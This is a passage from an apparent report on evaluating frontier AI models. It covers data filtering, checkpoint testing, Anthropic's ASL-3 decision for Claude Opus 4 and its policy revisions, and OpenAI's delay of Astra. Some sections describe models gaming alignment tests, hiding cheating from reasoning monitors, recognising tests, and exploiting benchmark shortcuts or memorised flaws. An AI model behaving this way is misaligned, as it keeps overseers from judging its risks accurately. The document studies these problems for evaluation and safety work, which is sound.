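The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest-scoring checkpoint will seem about 7.5 points better than the average one. Only 2² / (2² + 3.5²) of that gap, or about a quarter, is real. The true improvement is therefore a little under 2 points, which is roughly the gap to expect on a fresh set of questions.

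With 1,000 questions, the apparent improvement would be about 4.8 points and the real one about 2.9. A longer test therefore helps the team choose a better checkpoint and overstates the improvement less. Even with the short test, the team picks a checkpoint that is better on average, but the winning score makes the model look safer than it is.

If training changes only how a model answers the test, 1,000 questions of the same form will show the same misleading drop in score as 200. The model might fail to recall a fact when asked in the test's wording but still produce it in a conversation, or it might learn to choose wrong options whenever a question looks like WMDP.

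### Filtering the training data

Filtering keeps hazardous documents out of the training data, so the model has less to unlearn. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter used key terms that a language model listed from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's companion biology collection. It flagged any training document with at least two of those terms, about 8.4% of the main dataset. The stricter version removed every flagged document. A milder version used a second program, trained on labelled examples, to restore harmless documents to the data for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

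The team also found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions. To deal with such shortcuts, it made two smaller tests. One dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The other used 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself, without ever showing it the options together.

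The filtered models scored near chance on the test without visible options. Filtering also lowered scores on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but by less than circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of hazardous text. General knowledge did not appear to decline. The difference between the two biology results is a reason to use more than one format, since a team that ran only the test without visible options would have thought the knowledge was completely gone.

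The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models protected only after training could withstand. The test was demanding because the text came from the collection of papers behind WMDP's biology questions. But the filter's key terms came from the same collection, so the experiment shows how well filtering works when the filter's designers know which papers the questions are based on. Questions that independent evaluators write from other papers could provide stronger evidence.

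Filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues note that this matters for models that can search the web, though a person who can find the right document may gain little from the model.

In one failed experiment, the researchers had a model rewrite the biology papers with false content and mixed the results into the training data. They expected scores to fall further, but training on the false papers often raised them. They suspect that this biology-like text taught the models to exploit patterns in the questions. If they are right, scores can rise without any gain in knowledge, even on tests cleaned of known shortcuts.

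Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that it lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. The filtered model did not score significantly lower on tests of harmless abilities. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, the experiment gives little evidence about removing dangerous knowledge from a strong model.

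The team also relied on WMDP at several stages. It needed examples of harmful text to compare filters, so it had a model write answers to WMDP questions. It then trained models on the filtered data, measured them with WMDP, and chose the filter and cut-off after seeing those results. The reported drop is much larger than the stated margin of 0.4 points on each score, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. A different test of the same knowledge, used once at the end, would have given a cleaner estimate of the drop.

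The filter that did best on the artificial examples needed too much compute to run on all the data, so Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after a lighter filter. Filtering was meant to lower WMDP scores, but models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues think the artificial examples may have differed too much from real training documents. They discovered the problem only because they also trained and tested whole models, which is far slower than scoring a filter on examples.

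Researchers in 2026 have looked for more precise and more durable methods, often using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for weapons knowledge. Unwanted passages often appear inside harmless documents, so in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and Stanford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, this slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, while preserving related abilities. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added steps during training that suppress medical knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

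Knowledge removed from a model has sometimes been recovered. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which modest further training undid earlier unlearning methods. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that the effects of filtering were also reversible at relatively low cost in the models it examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Glarou and Jaggi's measure, the amount of training needed to regain the knowledge, is more useful than a single low score for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further.

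### Early warning at checkpoints

Developers also test checkpoints to find out whether a model is close to gaining a dangerous ability. Phuong explained that Google DeepMind intended its tests to give a positive result some time before a model became dangerous, so that the company had time to strengthen its safeguards. In the two or three months between two versions of its Gemini model in 2024, scores rose by 20% on most of these tests. A developer that tests only at the end of a long training run could easily miss the whole period in which a warning would have helped.

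How far below the capability threshold the warning should come depends on how fast scores are rising, how often the team tests, and how long it needs to respond. The team also has to allow for measurement error and for the better elicitation that users will discover later. A simple rule adds these up:

margin = growth per month × (months between tests + months to respond) + later elicitation gain + measurement error

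Suppose the score rises by 4 points a month, the team tests every two weeks, and new safeguards take a month to prepare. The score could then rise by 4 × 1.5 = 6 points before the safeguards are ready. If better elicitation could add another 6 points, and the team allows 7 points for error (twice the standard error on a 200-question test), the total margin is 19 points. With a threshold at 70%, the warning should come at 51%.

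Testing every week instead would reduce the margin by only 1 point. Using 800 questions instead of 200 would halve the measurement error and reduce the margin by 3.5 points, so this team would gain more from a longer test than from a more frequent one. But the calculation assumes steady growth, and frequent tests become much more valuable if an ability might appear suddenly.

The team can set the warning level low, since a false alarm at this stage usually leads only to more testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers starting with part of a benchmark and running the full benchmark only if the first results are close to an area of concern. Expert red-teaming and uplift trials can follow if the warning persists.

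Many tests also reveal little until late in training. A model that can't yet follow instructions may fail a question even if it has learned the relevant facts. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Lower perplexity on scientific papers suggests that the model is learning their content, and the measure changes gradually throughout training. Perplexity is useful as a warning, but it is a poor basis for approving a release because it can't show whether the model could guide a novice through an experiment.

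Phuong described measuring how much help a model needs on long tasks. If a model fails by itself, a person can choose the best of several next steps it proposes. Choosing one of eight options provides 3 bits of information, because 2³ = 8. A model that needed 40 bits of help in March and 12 in May has improved a great deal, though it would fail a pass-or-fail test both times. DeepMind hoped to plot the number of bits over time and predict when a model would need no help. In the talk, Phuong called this early work and said very little research existed on how to make such predictions.

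Some dangers arise before there is a final checkpoint to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests just before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees so they can examine models and company procedures during training.

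### When training removes the evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, advises assessors to consider whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Suppose a test catches a model lying about its work, and the developer trains it on such cases until it stops lying. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to be honest only in situations that resemble the test. It would pass the test either way, and an assessor who arrives afterwards would not see the failure that would have prompted a closer look.

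Cotra (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Training on a model's written reasoning creates a similar problem. If the developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but keep cheating. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had exposed models' reasoning to this kind of pressure.

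The problem is easier to investigate for dangerous knowledge than for dishonesty. Researchers can check whether a model has lost knowledge by training it on related material and seeing how quickly the knowledge returns, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Training a model to lie would make it lie whether or not it had lied before, so researchers would learn little about the original model.

Developers could help readers by reporting which tests influenced training. Without that information, outsiders have to guess at a lot, as a dispute over Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 shows. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the company seemed to run the same alignment tests on many checkpoints, use the results to guide training, and stop when enough tests passed. The released model could then be the first one to pass by luck, and might still fail similar tests that weren't used to select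 it. nostalgebraist also understood that the training data had included material used in one test, which is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

Two people who co-wrote the assessment replied. One said that the description was mostly wrong because the team kept changing its methods and hadn't worked very hard to make the model pass, but conceded that repeatedly improving a model until the best testers find nothing eventually leads to many of the same problems. The other acknowledged that the team had not kept training and testing completely separate. The team had not reserved any test for the end, but when a test had contributed a lot to training, it gave more weight to others. Both said that they had never meant the assessment to prove the model safe. Readers can learn more from these replies than from a list of scores about how separate training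 and testing were, and it would help them if every system card included a similar account for each test.

Companies have also disclosed little about filtering. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. An assessor who sees a low WMDP score needs those details to know whether WMDP was an independent test or the company used it to design its filter.

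### Fixing known failures and keeping a fair test

A developer can reasonably reply that it has to fix the faults it finds. Leaving a model willing to give weapons advice just to preserve a test would be irresponsible. The developer can fix a fault and still address METR's concern by training on some examples of it and keeping others as a held-out test, away from the training data and the people tuning the model. If the model improves on both sets, the fix probably works beyond the training examples.

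A held-out test loses value each time the developer acts on its result. nostalgebraist noted that if a model fails a final test and the developer tries to fix the model, the test has begun to guide training. Suppose a model with a serious fault has a one in ten chance of passing. If the developer makes five ineffective repairs and tests each new version, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. After ten attempts it is 65%. The developer should therefore publish the number of attempts with the final result, and use new questions after a failure whenever it can.

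Held-out questions also need to differ from the training examples in more than wording. WMDP's 122 private questions could check for knowledge close to what the public ones cover, but O'Brien and colleagues had to change the format to find out how much the scores depended on shortcuts. For behaviour, the larger problem is that a model may recognise any test as a test, even if the questions are kept secret. Apollo Research examined two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no extreme misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't treat the result as strong evidence, according to the system card that Ivanov quotes.

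Developers therefore also need other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits in which testers search for hidden faults, and acknowledges that each has gaps. Earlier checkpoints can also help. One of the Claude 4 co-authors argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point during development, and that the team had looked at early versions. This argument is reasonable if a model learned to deceive gradually, but less reassuring if it learned to hide its faults before anyone tested it.

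A developer who fixes a fault can keep the evidence of it by saving the faulty checkpoint, the original failure rate and a record of the training that followed. Assessors could then run new tests on both versions to see whether the fix holds. At present, assessors often see much less than this. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a closer arrangement, agreed in November 2026, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI studying how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

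## Biological weapons tests and the release of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards than any earlier model because its biology tests on the model could no longer show that the usual safeguards were enough. The tests informed one decision about a finished model, and Anthropic had written down beforehand what it would do if the results were unclear.

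### The rule and the people who applied it

The rule was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force at the release, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Earlier Claude models had ASL-2 safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds protection against people who persistently try to misuse the model. It also protects the model's weights from most attackers, though not from a state that targets the company directly.

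A model needed ASL-3 safeguards once it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was well below this threshold. It had to map the likely threats, produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try hard to elicit those skills from a version without refusals, and forecast how much results might improve before the next round of tests. If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply ASL-3 safeguards or interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it had to withdraw the model.

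The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision. In Patton's terms, they were the primary intended users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, one internal team ran the tests and wrote a report, a second team wrote a critique of it, and both documents went to the chief executive and the officer. The policy also required them to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, before going ahead. Nobody in this chain who could block the release was independent of the company selling the model, so the second team's critique only partly addressed the conflict of interest.

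Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training. Some did better on the weapons tests and others on the cyber or autonomy tests, so as a precaution the internal report included every snapshot's scores. This let decision-makers see the most worrying results instead of relying on one snapshot that might have scored low by luck.

### The uplift trial

The most important test measured whether Claude helped people plan a biological attack. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The table shows Anthropic's published results.

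| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had concluded from its analysis of the threat that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

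The uncertainty in the scores supports that decision. The account of the trial doesn't explain what the ± figures mean, but suppose they are standard deviations among participants, with nine people in each group. The relative standard error of the ratio is then roughly

√((13/25)² + (13/63)²) / √9 ≈ 0.19.

This gives a 95% range of about 1.7 to 3.6. If the ± figures are instead 95% margins on each average, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4, and if they are standard errors, it is even wider. All three ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true ratio was acceptable. With the same averages and the first reading, which is the most favourable, Anthropic would have needed about 80 people per group to put a one-sided 95% upper limit below 2.8.

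On that reading, the range for Sonnet 4 is about 1.1 to 2.5, which is below the limit. If the figures are 95% margins, the upper end is about 3.0, and the trial doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is below the limit either. The participants also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic needed its other tests to justify keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

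Every participant made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. This is mildly reassuring, but ten failures out of ten would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05).

### The other biology tests

Anthropic ran six kinds of test to decide whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Apart from the uplift trial, they were as follows.

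| Test | Level for concern | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of expert red-teaming | No fixed level; experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk in parts of the process, but critical errors remained |
| Two long virology tasks for an AI agent | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the expert average |
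| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | Beat experts on 17 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |

In another test, models had to design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Some designs met one requirement, but none met both.

The results were mixed. On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level that was supposed to indicate a need for ASL-3, though this was the best of five attempts. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, too high to rule out a need for ASL-3 but too low to establish one. Anthropic therefore weighed all the evidence in deciding to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, including red-teamers' finding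 that it was similar to Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic considered the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg, two researchers connected with the research group Epoch AI, wrote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that this was probably a mistake. The best score by any model was 43.8%, so the test could still distinguish better models from worse ones. Both positions make sense for different uses. The test was still useful for comparing models, but not for ruling out danger, because new models could be expected to pass the expert level. LAB-Bench was closer to saturation in the ordinary sense.

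Anthropic also had to check that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Opus 4 averaged 45% on a set of unusual biology questions, against 41% for Sonnet 3.7. It scored clearly below the lower threshold on four of six computational tasks, and an outside expert who questioned it for two days found no overall advance. Anthropic said it could confidently rule out the need for ASL-4, although it called its work on these threats preliminary and the biology questions weak evidence.

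### What "could not rule out" means

Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and that it was using ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". OpenAI has used similar wording about its own models. Under its policy, Anthropic could keep the lighter safeguards only if the evidence supported the claim that Opus 4 wasn't dangerous. The evidence no longer supported that claim, although it didn't show that the model was dangerous either. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which this might be true of new models.

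The situation arises because most of Anthropic's tests were easier than the real task. Anthropic called these "rule-out" evaluations. It had fewer of the harder "rule-in" evaluations because they usually need trials with people. As with WMDP, a low score on a rule-out evaluation is good evidence of safety, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger. As models improve and pass these easier tests, the developer loses its evidence of safety without gaining proof of danger.

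A small trial can be enough to justify precaution, which requires only that the chance of danger be high enough to warrant the safeguards. That threshold was 5% in the earlier worked example on the value of a test. An experiment in which people with the model scored more than twice as well as people without it makes a chance that high easy to believe, even with nine people in each group. Certifying safety is much harder. The developer has to show that even the upper end of the plausible range is acceptable, which takes far more participants. It also has to show that skill at writing a plan reliably predicts skill at carrying one out, and recruiting more people would not help with that.

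Anthropic's rule also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, because poor tests led to more safeguards and more expense. Poor tests would be convenient for a company that could use light safeguards until someone proved a model dangerous. Anthropic's incentive weakens once the safeguards are in place, because it can then sell the model without finding out whether it passed the threshold.

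Taking precautions was fairly easy in this case. The main new deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. When Anthropic repeated its biology-related misuse prompts with the new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. Anthropic later described the burden of ASL-3 on its operations as reasonable. A company can much more easily follow a rule that requires it to act under uncertainty if it only has to add a filter rather than cancel a product.

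### Whether the tests measure weapons risk

The Opus 4 release prompted Ho and Berg to examine the biology tests of eight AI companies. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Much of the evidence came from automatically graded question sets, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

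They thought some of these sets were much better than others. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in the laboratory, including things experts know from experience and rarely write down. Part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP often read like a science quiz, perhaps because it was built with unlearning in mind.

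Ho and Berg's main complaint about the less public tests was that outsiders couldn't tell what the tests measured. Anthropic did not publish the rubric for its uplift trial or say how it had chosen its limits. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the group using the model would have had to average 125% to reach a ratio of 5. If scores are capped at 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, and the trial could never have shown significant additional risk by that measure. It could only have cleared the model or been inconclusive. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but didn't explain how to calculate it. Ho and Berg guessed that it was the gain divided by the score with the model, which is exactly 0.8 when the ratio is 5, so this limit would have the same problem.

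Some of the secrecy may keep useful information from attackers. Ho and Berg said it raised the question of whether the evaluations were for the public and scientists, the companies themselves, or policymakers. The chief executive could see the rubric, so the test may have served him well enough, but an outside reader had to trust a company with a commercial reason to understate the danger. Ho and Berg also acknowledged that Anthropic had published more about its biology tests than any of the other seven companies.

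Ho and Berg then considered the strongest doubts about AI and biological weapons. Making a virus takes manual skill, which people acquire by practice, and a laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. The companies' tests did not measure manual skill and barely addressed access to laboratories. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might overstate both obstacles, since virologists did not treat manual skill as a central concern and many people already have access to laboratories. They suggested that companies could run regular laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, but warned that these could also mislead. A trial that supplies a working laboratory removes an obstacle that real attackers would face, and one that lasts a few weeks may underestimate what determined people could do with more time.

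Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in using ASL-3, because the danger was still plausible after the tests. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to anyone who cites the results as proof that Opus 4 could help amateurs build a biological weapon.

A few months later, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic described an AI-assisted biological attack as unlikely but potentially very destructive, since a virus can spread far beyond its first target. It argued that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits were already removing some of the practical obstacles. It agreed that written plans are an imperfect substitute for real attempts, but thought the trial showed that a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet could.

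It also described a small 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people did basic biology procedures with or without Claude. The model made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took their performance as a sign that manual skill might be less of an obstacle than sceptics believed. Eight people doing simple procedures is very weak evidence for that, as Anthropic partly acknowledged. Hong and colleagues' much larger trial, in which few novices finished, suggests that practical skill is a serious obstacle.

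### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its policy. The table, based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists the changes that matter most for evaluations.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with safeguards tied to AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A positive case for safety replaces tests specified in advance; full testing at least every six months instead of three |
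| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, introducing regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
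| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; public versions must disclose where Anthropic has removed text |

Anthropic made several of the changes because of problems with testing. According to Anthropic, some evaluations in the first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the three-month schedule pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance partly because its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one. The rule it applied to Opus 4, which dates from version 2.0, gave testers more freedom, but outsiders could no longer know beforehand which score would count against a model.

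By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that the capability thresholds themselves were the problem. It had expected them to be clear moments when it could show governments and other companies that a danger had arrived (Anthropic, 2026). In practice, models entered a "zone of ambiguity" where they passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic could still act cautiously on its own, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had only a weak argument that others should do the same.

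A similar problem had appeared with AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model could not fully replace a junior researcher but admitted that ruling this out increasingly depended on subjective assessments.

Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to measurement. It thought the US political climate had turned against safety regulation, and that one company acting alone might be unable to meet the standards it had planned for more capable models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

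Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse, but says it can't commit to following the more demanding industry recommendations on its own. Those recommendations call for developers to make a "strong argument" that risks are contained, but don't specify test results or a fixed list of safeguards.

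The new Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover all of the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Under version 3.4, a report must describe the threats, the test results and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also review the previous report and describe any safeguards that have changed or failed since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight numbered claims, which readers can dispute individually.

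More people use the reports than used the Opus 4 tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve them. At least 200 employees receive the full text, the board and the trust receive it after approval, and the public can read a redacted version. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The question has also changed from which safeguards one model needs to whether the company's overall conduct is acceptably safe.

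### A better match or a lost gate

Much of the useful evidence isn't available before a model is released. Laboratory trials take months, and developers can learn whether a model's safeguards work only once it is in use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attempts to misuse Claude that the company disrupted over about eight months, including some involving biology. The report covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected, but no test before release could have provided this evidence. A regular report can combine such evidence with capability tests, which alone measure only part of the risk.

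In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off during 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over eleven months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). It then downgraded its own verdict from February. Webull, an online brokerage that also carries news, reported that the company had fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse. A capability test could not have found this problem, because Anthropic had failed to use the safeguards that such tests had led it to adopt. Periodic reporting was a slow way to find it, since the filters had been off for most of a year.

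Outside reviewers can also correct the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated AI research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Given the corrections METR expected from Anthropic, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no further objection to how the company presented the evidence. METR still thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Version 3.4 requires outside review only when a report covers models above the AI research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk, or when the trust asks for it.

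The case against version 3 is that it removed the rule that made uncertainty about a model's capabilities a problem for Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, points out that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 3.4, Anthropic firmly promises to delay in two situations: when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when every competitor that has or will soon have one has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. If a competitor is close behind and lacks such measures, the policy doesn't require a delay. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could then let the least careful companies set the pace of development. That may be right, but under this policy the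 result of an evaluation no longer determines what the company will do.

The change matters most for the higher thresholds. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that this conclusion depended mostly on work with possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Under the rule used for Opus 4, critics could have argued that work with so few experts couldn't rule out the danger, so Anthropic had to adopt the next level of safeguards. Critics can still argue that the evidence is thin, but thin evidence no longer triggers a fixed response.

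The old gate was also weaker than it looked. Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so nobody knew what the next gate would require. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, notes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But a company has to abandon a published rule openly and explain why, as Anthropic did in February 2026, whereas a company that has promised only to weigh the risks can lower its standards without changing its policy.

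Anthropic could also combine Risk Reports with release gates. It could keep the reports for outside scrutiny and for evidence that takes time to gather, and state before each major release which results would stop it. Version 3.4 already requires the company to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and that analysis could include the statement.

Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes hold models back without a binding rule. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed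 of AI development. Such laws would let people outside the company make part of the release decision.

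## Cybersecurity tests and the delay of OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI applied a rule much like the one Anthropic had used for Opus 4, but this rule covered cyberattacks and the model, Astra, was still in development. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might be able to break into well-defended computer systems by itself. The company slowed its work on Astra, tested it further, and released it four weeks later with limits on who could use its strongest abilities.

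### The rule and the timeline

The rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy first published in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects them. A board committee oversees these decisions and is the only check outside management.

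In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert advice. It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had volunteered the news of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*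 (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development because of safety concerns.

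OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Customers got the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

### How OpenAI assembled the evidence

OpenAI's benchmarks included ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a description of each flaw, the vulnerable code and the fix, and has to build a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning that OpenAI tested.

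A model can get a perfect score on this benchmark without being perfectly reliable, because it gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds completely. Suppose each attempt has a 56% chance of success on every flaw. The model's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is then 1 − 0.44⁵, or about 98.4%, and its chance of doing so on all 41 flaws is about 50%. The test could no longer measure how far Astra's success rate per attempt exceeded 56%.

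OpenAI also suspected contamination, since the flaws were public. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. The attack worked, but it was evidence of memorization as much as of skill.

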